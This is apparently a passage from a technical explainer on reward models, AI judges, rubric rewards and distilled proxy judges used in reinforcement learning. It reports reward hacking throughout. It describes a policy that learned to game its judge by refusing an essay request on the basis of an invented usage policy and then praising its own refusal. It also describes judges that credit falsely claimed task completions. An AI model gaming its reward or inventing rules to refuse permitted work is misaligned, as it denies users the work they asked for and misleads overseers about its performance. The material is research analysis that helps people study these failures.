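The reward model matched people when the better summary was the longer one, but fell ten points behind them when it was the shorter one (nearly fourteen points, according to the paper's main text). On ordinary pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the bias toward longer summaries was slight. Labellers chose the longer summary 57% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 60% of the time. An average over ordinary pairs can therefore look harmless even when the error is large on pairs where the shorter summary is better.

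In artificial tests, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. But the smaller model usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. Many other Reddit posts do ask for advice, so the model had probably learned to associate the question with good summaries. The larger model mostly did not make this mistake.

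Improved reward models can still be biased by length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on answers to grade-school maths questions that were made much wordier but kept correct. An older model rewarded the padding, but state-of-the-art ones could overcorrect and penalise it. An auditor can also test for the bias using real votes. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, even though the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relied on length and formatting alone would get almost all of these pairs wrong.

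Sycophancy, a preference for agreeing with the user, is harder to isolate than length because it can't be measured by counting words. It may start with the raters, if they choose agreeable responses more often than they should. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports an experiment in which Beigi and colleagues found that sycophancy and length are closely linked inside a reward model. Responses that exploited either bias produced nearly the same pattern in the model's internal representation, and a detector trained on one kind also detected the other. When the researchers optimised a policy to exploit only one of the biases, the other increased too. Correcting for length alone may therefore leave much of the problem in place. The same paper reports that reward models treat a confident tone as a sign of quality, which encourages a policy to drop its hedges even when it is uncertain.

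Some of these shortcuts come from the raters. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to summarise text, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Checking for copying is also quick, so labellers in a hurry may have relied on it. Because the reward model had learned what the labellers rewarded, greater accuracy on their comparisons would not have exposed the problem.

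### Why old comparisons fail on new outputs

The loss covers only labelled pairs. If a fault never appears in those pairs, or appears equally in both responses, training does not teach the reward model to penalise it. This matters little until reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the training pairs.

Christiano and colleagues' one-sided Pong player, described earlier, is an example. The labels came from the game's true score rather than from people, so human error cannot explain the failure. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so the reward model probably learned far more about defending than attacking from early clips. The researchers attribute the failure to the reward model capturing only part of the true reward and the player then maximising that part.

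Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of collecting human labels for language models that summarize text. One reward model learned from 60,000 judgements of the original model's summaries. The other learned from the same number of judgements, but many were of summaries that the policy wrote during training, and the researchers retrained this reward model 19 times along the way. Three labellers then compared the resulting policies on 1,024 Reddit posts and 1,024 news articles. A majority preferred the policy trained with fresh labels on 64% of the posts and 65% of the articles, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The policy trained only on labels of the original model's summaries often wrote inaccurate summaries.

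The size of that advantage is uncertain because training runs varied considerably. In the same set of results, a Reddit model trained on 30,000 labels beat one trained on 60,000 in 60% of comparisons. Policies trained on old labels did as well as those trained on fresh ones when the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Those tasks needed only about 5,000 comparisons, and cheerfulness may be easy enough to recognise that a reward model can judge it in text unlike its training examples.

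Including some optimised outputs in the training data does not fully solve the problem either. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward models on data that included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies already optimised against an earlier reward model. The larger reward model's agreement with labellers still fell by the seven points described earlier, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model's fell by ten, from 67.5% to 57.4%, though harder pairs account for part of each drop. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) still lists keeping the reward accurate as the policy changes among the key challenges of this kind of training.

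## Letting an AI judge supply the labels

A reward model saves people from scoring training outputs, but they still have to label the comparisons it learns from. Developers can instead prompt a language model to compare or grade outputs and use its verdicts in place of human ratings. Training on these verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers output A to output B with the probability that an AI judge does.

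### From instructions to a reward

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), the judge's prompt opens with instructions, which can be one sentence asking for the better summary or a full guide like those given to human labellers. The source text follows, then the two candidate summaries, numbered 1 and 2, and the prompt ends where the judge should write its choice. The researchers take the probabilities the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to add up to one.

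The order of the candidates can affect the verdict, so the judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the two results are averaged. If the judge gives response A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label for A is 60%. If the judge gives 90% to whichever response comes first, the average is 50%, and the label is a tie.

The reward model can learn from these "soft" labels with a small change to its loss. For a label of p in favour of A,

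loss = −p · log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) · log σ(r_B − r_A)

As with human choices, the loss is lowest when the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). The rest of the training is the same as with human labels.

Developers can also skip the reward model and use the judge's scores directly as rewards. In Lee and colleagues' version, the judge rates each response from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge puts 20% on 6, 50% on 7 and 30% on 8, the reward is 7.1, so two responses whose most likely score is 7 can receive different rewards. This method avoids having a reward model that becomes outdated as the policy changes, but the judge has to read every response the policy writes, unless developers compress the judge into a smaller model.

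### Constitutional AI

In the first large test, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. For harmlessness, people supplied only a "constitution" of 16 written principles and a few worked examples. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

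In the first stage, a helpful model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful content. It then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time under a randomly chosen principle. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. In the second stage, this fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of 182,831 such prompts, and a separate language model chose the less harmful one, again under a randomly chosen principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied over 40% of the labels.

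Soft labels, which preserve the judge's confidence, worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it settled on one answer, so its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1 and the resulting policies became extreme. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% gave better results. To match a label of 99%, the reward model has to score the two responses 4.6 points apart, compared with 0.4 points for a label of 60%.

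Crowdworkers found the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human feedback, with little loss of helpfulness. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the label source, because the instructions to workers had also changed. The human labels for harm were collected earlier, under instructions that probably led workers to reward evasive answers. The new evaluation instructed workers to prefer answers that engaged with the request and explained any objection.

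A practical advantage of AI labels is that developers can change the criteria by editing a sentence and running the judge again. For example, over-trained models scolded users or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", and rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### AI and human labels on the same tasks

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels more directly. They trained one policy on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, using the same prompts and number of comparisons. The policies and reward models were versions of the smallest PaLM 2 model. People then compared each policy's outputs with those of the starting model.

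| Human evaluation | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In side-by-side comparisons, people liked the two summarisation policies equally and the two helpfulness policies about equally. More than half of each summarisation policy's lead over the starting model came from writing longer summaries, whichever labels it was trained on.

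The judge agreed with labellers on 78% of summary pairs, while people agreed with one another on 73% to 77%. The comparison favours the judge because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which labellers had chosen with high confidence. Agreement was lower for dialogue, at about 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

A much weaker judge still produced a useful signal. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with human labellers on only 62.7% of summary pairs, yet a policy trained on its labels beat the starting model 68% of the time. When the same small model supplied the reward directly, without a separate reward model, the win rate rose to 74%. Some of that improvement may come from avoiding a reward model that goes out of date as the policy changes, and some from avoiding the errors a reward model makes when it imitates the judge.

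Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI estimate used GPT-4's prices at the time and included judging each pair in both orders and writing out the reasoning. At those prices, labelling the 92,000 comparisons in the summarisation dataset would cost about $5,500 with the model and $62,000 with people.

### Why AlpacaFarm added noise

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator in which researchers can try out training methods without paying people each time. Crowdworkers cost $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons, plus $242 for every model evaluated. Simulated training labels cost $6 per thousand, a fiftieth of the human price.

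A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, almost as often as a fourth crowdworker did (66%), but it gave misleading results in training. With human labels, the policies' win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The fall did not appear when GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the evaluation. This setup also made best-of-n with 1,024 samples look far better than reinforcement learning. With human labels and human evaluation, best-of-n won 51% of comparisons with a reference model, while reinforcement learning won 55%.

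Dubois and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was too consistent. A crowdworker label differed from the majority of three other crowdworker labels 35% of the time, while a GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three other GPT-4 labels only 10% of the time. They therefore built 13 simulated annotators using several OpenAI models and different prompts, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

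Random flips do not change which response is ahead. If the annotators would choose A 90% of the time, flipping a quarter of the labels leaves A ahead at

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%

But the reward gap behind those choices shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.8, so with the same number of comparisons, the reward model can more easily learn chance patterns in the labels. A policy optimised against it then has more errors to exploit.

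Adding the noise brought back the rise and fall. The pattern was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the flips, but it seemed to appear with the flips alone. In every version, the same source supplied the training labels and the evaluation, although the simulated evaluation left out the flips, so the fall did not come from a difference in preferences between trainer and grader. Because GPT-4 was also grading a model trained on its own labels, its steady curve does not show that people would have kept liking the outputs.

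Adding noise to the AI judge's labels made the simulator more realistic, but policies trained on those labels performed worse. People preferred the output of a policy trained on the noisy labels to the reference model's 43% of the time, no better than the 44% for the model before any feedback. The rate was 50% for a policy trained on GPT-4's labels and 55% for one trained on human labels. The simulator still ranked training methods almost exactly as the human pipeline did, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

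### Scoring against written criteria

A preference label doesn't include the reason for the choice. Many newer judges write an explanation before each verdict, and many check the response against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, usually with access to a reference answer, and weight each one by marking it as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The reward is the weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the total weight.

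Suppose a question about chest pain has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to seek emergency care (essential) | 1.0 | Yes |
| Asks about other symptoms (important) | 0.7 | No |
| Explains the reason briefly (optional) | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids false reassurance (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes |

The reward is 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. In another version, which did better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10.

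The researchers tested several rewards on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's 1–10 score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's 1–10 score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

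HealthBench also uses rubrics for grading, and in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both supplied the training rewards and graded the test answers. Some of the gain could therefore come from the trained model learning to satisfy that judge. Rubric training also improved scores on multiple-choice science questions by up to 7% in relative terms, an improvement that is harder to explain that way.

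Rubric rewards can now be very cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a run of 50 training steps in which the judge scored some 12,800 responses on seven or so criteria each for about $12, or roughly a tenth of a cent per response. Other models can also write the criteria, and developers can still tie those criteria to human judgement. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) rewards the model that writes a rubric when its criteria rank the report people preferred above the one they rejected.

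*SIMA 2* (2025) describes using an AI judge to train the Google DeepMind agent of the same name, which acts in virtual worlds. One Gemini model gives the agent tasks, a Gemini-based reward model scores its attempts, and the agent trains on the scored experience.

A rubric reward can fail because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Three frontier models from different companies rechecked the verdicts. At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three checkers. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65%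 with GPT-4o-mini and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge. A typical mistake was to credit a two-part criterion when the response met only one part.

A stronger judge did not make up for gaps in the rubric. On medical questions, with the stronger judge used in training, the three checkers rated the trained model above the original on 86% of prompts when they had the rubric. Without it, they rated the original higher on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% went to checking that claims were true or that faults were absent. The checkers were also models, so their verdicts might reflect their own biases, although a bias toward long answers would have favoured the trained model.

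### Errors that AI judges repeat

Order effects are easy to measure by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Lee and colleagues found that the largest PaLM 2 judge chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, the middle-sized one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In these cases, the largest nearly always chose the first response and the other two nearly always chose the second. Averaging the two orders removes most of this bias, but for more than half the pairs it leaves the smallest judge's labels with little information about which response is better.

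Presentation can mislead an AI judge regardless of the order in which it sees the responses. *Reward Engine* (2026) gives the example of a weekly business report that lists the completion rate as 92% when the source data give 78%. Such a report can pass a judge that grades overall quality, even though a simple calculation would expose the error.

Researchers also worry that a judge will favour text in its own style. AlpacaFarm's results are only weak evidence of this. Its judges, all OpenAI models, gave GPT-4 a win rate of 79% where people gave it 70%, and ChatGPT 61% where people gave it 53%. But they gave Davinci001, an older OpenAI model, 24% where people gave it 33%. A general preference for the style of newer chat models would explain these results just as well. Separating the two explanations would require judges from several companies to grade the same outputs, with human ratings for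 comparison.

A judge from the same model family as the policy may share its errors and therefore reward them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that correlated errors become a bigger problem as feedback depends less on independent evidence. *MatrixReward* (2026) uses such a pairing, in which the policy is a Qwen model and a larger Qwen model both supplies the rewards and grades the final results.

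There is little direct evidence that a judge is less reliable when it shares a model family with the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a Qwen judge wrongly credited Qwen answers on 37% of medical criteria, while GPT-4o-mini did so on 10%, but the Qwen judge may be lenient towards all models. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small Qwen policy on maths problems against a slightly larger Qwen judge. True performance collapsed even though the judge was given the right answers, but a judge that small might fail with any policy. By contrast, Lee and colleagues used one model as both the judge and the starting policy for helpful dialogue, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

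### Consistent judges and inconsistent people

The main argument for AI judges, apart from cost, is that they are more consistent than a single human rater, who often reverses earlier choices. Whether this makes their labels better depends on the kind of error. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons, but if a judge is biased toward long or confident answers, collecting more of its labels only makes the reward model reproduce that bias more exactly. Consistency can also hide real disagreement. The three psychiatrists described earlier had different ideas of good care, and a judge that always sided with one of them would look perfectly reliable.

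The two direct comparisons had different results. Lee and colleagues found AI labels as good as human ones on two tasks and better on harmlessness. In AlpacaFarm, human labels produced the better policy, although GPT-4 was more consistent than the crowdworkers and agreed with their majority view about as often as a single crowdworker did. Both studies compared equal numbers of AI and human labels. At Lee and colleagues' prices, the same money would buy eleven AI labels for each human one, which would further reduce random error but would not remove the judge's biases.

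A developer choosing between an AI judge and human raters can start with a few hundred pairs of responses from the task, each rated by several people. The developer then sets aside one person's ratings and compares how often that person and the judge agree with the majority of the other raters. With 300 pairs, each agreement rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the test can detect a bad judge but not a small difference between good ones. Some of the pairs should be ones in which the better response is shorter or plainer.

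Agreement with human preferences is not enough to decide between human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on AI labels from different prompts. One predicted human choices better than the other (77.9% against 74.2%) but led to a worse policy, and people preferred the other policy's summaries 59% of the time (55% after adjusting for length). The strongest evidence therefore comes from a small trial in which the developer spends the same amount on each kind of label, trains a policy on each, and asks people to compare the outputs without knowing which is which.

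Developers can also combine human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues gained nothing by simply pooling them for summaries, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites later work on using a small set of high-quality human labels alongside many biased AI ones.

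## Training a cheap proxy to imitate an expensive judge

AI labels usually cost less than human ones, but the most reliable AI judges can still be too expensive to score every output in a training run. Developers can instead collect a limited number of verdicts from such a judge and train a cheaper proxy to reproduce them, a method researchers call *distillation*.

### What a reliable verdict costs

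A computer-use agent operates a browser, phone or desktop computer by clicking and typing. A judge reads a record of the agent's actions and screenshots and decides whether the agent completed its task. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 AI judges on 1,019 such records, which people had spent about 800 hours labelling. It also set aside 284 hard cases, most of them records on which the human labellers had at first disagreed.

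| Judge | Price for all 1,019 records | Accuracy, all records | Accuracy, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86.04 | 89.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $45.44 | 89.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | 87.0% | 57.0% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.1% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $1.36 | 76.7% | 39.4% |

On the full set, Opus costs 43 times as much as Gemini 3 Flash but is less than three points more accurate. On the hard cases, the accuracy gap is nearly 13 points. Flash's typical mistake there is to pass failed work, and it caught only 44% of the hard failures, while Opus caught 70%. This mistake is harmful for training because a policy trained on Flash's verdicts would often earn a reward for falsely claiming to have finished a task.

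Even a modest training run needs far more than 1,019 verdicts. With 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts at each task, the judge must evaluate 51,200 records. Sun and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $4,000 with Opus, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, a small judge they distilled.

The researchers trained the small model from Qwen3.5-9B, the model in the last row. Several strong judges scored a large pool of records, and the researchers kept only the records on which the verdicts were nearly unanimous. The small model then learned to write out a strong judge's reasoning and verdict. A final round of reinforcement learning concentrated on failures that looked like successes. On the hard cases, the share of failures the model caught rose from 14% to 58%, while the share of real successes it accepted fell from 98% to 66%.

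Building a proxy also costs money. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the cost of distilling one 8-billion-parameter judge at about $340, of which $130 paid for the teacher's answers. Dividing the cost of building a proxy by the saving per verdict gives the point at which it pays for itself. GPT-5.5 costs about 4.5 cents per computer-use record, so a $340 proxy as cheap to run as OS-Shepherd would break even after some 7,900 verdicts, less than a sixth of one training run. (OS-Shepherd, with nearly 100,000 training samples, must have cost much more to build.)

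A proxy saves less money per check when the judge has less to read. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to check short written instructions for everyday tasks, at about $15 for 7,000 checks, or a fifth of a cent each. At that price, a $340 proxy would have to replace about 160,000 checks to pay for itself.

### Turning a judge into programs

A proxy can be a set of short programs instead of a neural network. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short Python programs that score a response. Each program assesses a general criterion, such as logical coherence, by measuring features of the text, such as how much the vocabulary shifts from one part of an answer to the next. The researchers used 500 labelled pairs to discard weak programs, decide when each remaining program should abstain, and weight its votes.

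Writing the programs cost $7.21. Labelling 20,000 pairs with GPT-4 would have cost $363.97, about 50 times as much, and the gap widens with more pairs because the programs cost almost nothing to run. Across five datasets, the programs picked the preferred answer 78% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5. They were about as accurate as a 13-billion-parameter language model and ran 47 times as fast.

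The programs' labels were cheaper but less faithful than GPT-4's. A reward model trained on them reached 92.2% accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, against 97.2% for one trained on GPT-4's labels. That test probably favours GPT-4, which had originally labelled the dataset. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the model trained on the programs' labels did better, scoring 55.8% against 52.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so neither model would be much use outside its own dataset.

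Anyone can read the programs and correct them. When Huang and colleagues added lists and other formatting to one of two equally good responses, the programs changed their verdict 23% of the time. After a coding agent removed the bonuses for bullet points and numbered lists, the figure fell to 14%. But the formatted response won slightly more often, 53% of the time instead of 49%, so a visible bias is not always easy to remove.

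Huang and colleagues trained reward models on the programs' labels but did not train a policy directly against the programs. A policy trained that way would probably learn to produce whatever features the code counts. The programs look safer as a filter that labels the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a language model. When the second judge was a small language model, this arrangement was usually most accurate if the programs passed on 32% to 42% of the pairs.

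### Ye and Benton's experiments

Matching a judge on a fixed set of outputs is easier than guiding a policy that keeps changing. Ye and Benton tested proxies in policy training on the two tasks introduced earlier. Qwen3-8B wrote the short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the experiment plans, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output, reasoned about the score, and then gave a number from 0 to 100.

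The proxy and the policy started from the same model, so Qwen graded Qwen's stories and Haiku graded Haiku's plans. This setup simulates a future in which human experts can judge a model's work well but have time to read very little of it, and the only judge available for the rest is no more capable than the model in training.

To measure success, Ye and Benton took as their benchmark the runs described earlier, in which the expert scored all of the roughly 100,000 outputs. The stories gained 39 points and the plans gained 18. They then calculated the *performance gap recovered* by each cheaper method:

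gap recovered = (score with the proxy − starting score) / (score with direct expert training − starting score)

The expert supplies all the scores in this formula, so recovering 35% of the gap means gaining about 14 points for the stories and 6 for the plans.

Their main procedure for proxies taught through the prompt is a loop:

1. The policy writes new outputs, and the expert grades a sample of them.
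2. The researchers use the expert's gradings to update the proxy.
3. The policy trains against the proxy for 50 steps.
4. The expert grades 100 of the policy's latest outputs. If the average score has fallen by at least one standard deviation, the researchers return to step 1. Otherwise, they repeat step 3.

Ye and Benton ran regular checks because they found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. Fine-tuned proxies were more robust, so the researchers skipped the checks for those and updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps.

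| How the proxy learned | Stories: gap recovered | Plans: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Given only the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric in the prompt | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert gradings | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Graded examples for each task in the prompt | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer | No improvement |
| Fine-tuning on full gradings, smaller dataset | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
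| Fine-tuning on full gradings, largest dataset | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

### Teaching through the prompt

To write a rubric, a strong language model read ten outputs with the expert's and the proxy's gradings of each, and looked for what the proxy had missed. For the stories, the researchers generated 20 grading prompts this way, tested how well the proxy agreed with the expert under each, and averaged the scores from the best three.

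Only a small share of the expert's grading went into teaching the proxy. Ten gradings were enough to write a rubric, but choosing between rubrics took 800 graded stories, and each check for over-optimisation took another 100. A developer who already had a reliable way to choose a rubric could avoid most of that grading.

The rubrics stopped helping after the first update. Later versions could not restore the proxy's agreement with the expert to its level before training, and the proxy gave nearly all the new stories high scores. For the plans, rubrics did no better than the expert's original instructions, perhaps because Haiku could already grade the plans well enough without them.

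Putting five of the expert's full gradings into the prompt worked even less well. With some of these prompts, the proxy's grades closely matched the expert's on the policy's early stories, yet the policy over-optimised against the proxy sooner than it did with the rubrics. Giving each story topic its own examples recovered about 35% of the gap but did not help with the plans. Ye and Benton also tried asking the expert about the outputs on which the proxy was least consistent or disagreed most with the expert. Neither choice produced a better proxy than picking outputs at random.

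### Teaching through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the proxy's weights, so the proxy can learn from thousands of gradings, whereas a prompt holds five or ten. It learns to write the expert's whole response, from the critique to the final score. Training on only a few gradings made the proxy worse than the untrained model, and the researchers recommend starting with a large batch. For the stories, their smallest run started with 3,000 gradings and added 1,500 at each update, while their largest started with 20,000 and added 10,000.

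The updates mattered because the proxy had to learn about outputs that the original policy never produced. In a separate test, Ye and Benton trained a new story policy from scratch against the proxy from each successive round. Training against the first proxy, which had been trained only on the original policy's stories, did not recover the full gap, but training against the second or third did. The proxies had all agreed with the expert about equally well on the original policy's stories.

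A proxy trained only on the expert's scores did much worse. It had as much data as the largest run and was also updated during training, yet the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps every time. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but that agreement quickly fell again.

### Why a critique may teach more than a score

A proxy trained only on scores has to infer what makes a story bad by comparing many scored stories, and it may learn a shortcut such as length instead. Scores are also noisy. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of four to five points, so a small difference between two stories' scores may not reflect a difference in quality. A critique can identify specific flaws, such as a flat ending or a contradiction in the third paragraph, which the proxy can learn to look for in other stories.

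One of Ye and Benton's variations supports this explanation. They showed the proxy the expert's critique without the score, had it write its own grading, and trained it to produce that grading without seeing the critique. This proxy did as well as one shown the critique and score together. An expert might therefore not need to give scores, which would help if people find it easier to describe a story's faults than to choose a number between 0 and 100.

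But the proxy trained on critiques also generated written reasoning before giving a score, while the one trained on scores produced a number immediately. The extra reasoning could explain some of the critique-trained proxy's advantage.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the two explanations in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9.

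| Qwen judge | Agreement with the gold standard (100 is perfect) | Gold-standard score of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, learned scores only, no written reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasons in writing, learned from scores only | 85.1 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasons in writing, learned from the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

Both 4-billion-parameter judges reasoned before scoring and agreed with the gold standard almost equally often, but only the one that had learned from the gold standard's reasoning was useful in training. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric written by the gold standard raised its agreement to 89.7 but did not prevent over-optimisation. The most effective judges wrote nearly 1,000 tokens per verdict, and the researchers set aside as much hardware for the judge as for training the policy. Judges taught to reason in about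 40 tokens were easier to exploit.

Liu and colleagues read the outputs behind the rising scores and found that the policy had learned to cheat. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, cited an invented usage policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising the refusal. The pattern was consistent across the more than 100 outputs they inspected. The proxy had picked up this weakness from the gold standard, which rewarded the trick even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to forbid it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

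Bare labels can also work if each one records the answer to a narrow question. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o whether a response met each criterion in a rubric. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the yes-or-no answers from the hidden state of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, leaving the model unchanged. Training with this proxy raised a policy's score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts raised the score only to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time.

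The larger judge was not trained on GPT-4o's labels, so the result does not show that training on labels helps more than reasoning. A small model's hidden state can, however, contain the information needed for a good verdict even when the model's own verdicts are poor. When Xie and colleagues prompted the 1.7-billion-parameter model for verdicts, it scored 0.443 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, while the classifier that used its hidden state scored 0.835. The rubric may have made reasoning less necessary, because it already divided the overall judgement into seven or eight specific ones.

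### How far the results extend

Ye and Benton's expert was a language model that wrote critiques in a consistent format. Human experts would get tired, disagree more, and need time to write their critiques. If scoring a story took five minutes and writing a critique took 20, using a twentieth as many gradings would save only four-fifths of the expert's time.

The study covers two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and identical settings sometimes gave noticeably different results. The differences between fine-tuning and prompting exceed that variation, but small differences between prompts may not. For the plans, the proxy and the expert were both Claude models, and shared training may have made the expert easier to imitate. This could help explain why the plans needed fewer gradings than the stories.

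### Correlation between proxy and expert

Ye and Benton needed a way to compare proxies without running a full training run for each one. In the approximation given earlier, training makes a response likelier in proportion to its advantage A. If the proxy supplies the advantage, one step changes the expert's average score by approximately

η × the average of A_proxy × A_expert

where η is the step size. The expert's score should rise if responses that the proxy rates above average are usually ones that the expert rates above average too. To put proxies on a common scale, Ye and Benton calculate the correlation between the two advantages for each prompt and then average it over prompts.

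Calculating a single correlation across all prompts can be badly misleading, as this invented example shows.

| Response | Expert's score | Proxy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, response A | 80 | 75 |
| Prompt 1, response B | 70 | 85 |
| Prompt 2, response C | 40 | 35 |
| Prompt 2, response D | 30 | 45 |

Across all four responses the correlation is 0.88, because the proxy correctly gives higher scores to responses to the first prompt. But it ranks the two responses to each prompt in the wrong order, so the correlation within each prompt is −1. Policy training compares only responses to the same prompt, so this proxy would push the policy in the wrong direction every time.

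The measure helped in choosing between similar proxies, such as two rubrics, where the one with the higher correlation usually led to a better policy. It was less reliable for comparing different methods. The example prompts, for instance, correlated well but still failed. A precise estimate also takes around 1,000 expert gradings, which is a lot for a method that uses 3,000.

A positive correlation did not guarantee improvement either. The formula describes one small step, and Ye and Benton found that it nearly always predicted a rise in the expert's score, even when the score was falling. They suspect sudden failures, such as incoherent or extremely long stories, which can lower the score much faster than ordinary improvements raise it. The correlation also falls during training and tends to fall fastest for the proxies that are easiest to exploit.

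### How errors add up

Suppose a reward model agrees with people on 73% of pairs, and a proxy trained to imitate it agrees with the reward model on 85%. The proxy matches people when it follows the reward model on a pair that the reward model got right, or departs from it on a pair that it got wrong. If the departures are unrelated to the reward model's mistakes,

agreement with people = 0.73 × 0.85 + 0.27 × 0.15 = 66%

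Guessing would agree with people 50% of the time, so the judge's 73% agreement is 23 points above chance, and the proxy's 66% is only 16 points above. Each further imitation with 85% agreement multiplies the remaining margin by 0.7, so a model trained to imitate the proxy would agree with people only 61% of the time.

The true figure depends on where the proxy's departures fall.

| Where the proxy departs from the reward model (15% of pairs) | Agreement with people |
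|---|---|
| Only on pairs the reward model got wrong | 88% |
| On close calls, where the reward model is right half the time | 73% |
| Unrelated to the reward model's mistakes | 66% |
| Only on pairs the reward model got right | 58% |

In the last row, the proxy repeats all of the reward model's mistakes and adds its own. Something close to this could happen if both models favour long answers, because they would make the same mistakes on pairs where the longer answer is worse. An auditor who saw only the 85% agreement could not tell this proxy from the one in the first row.

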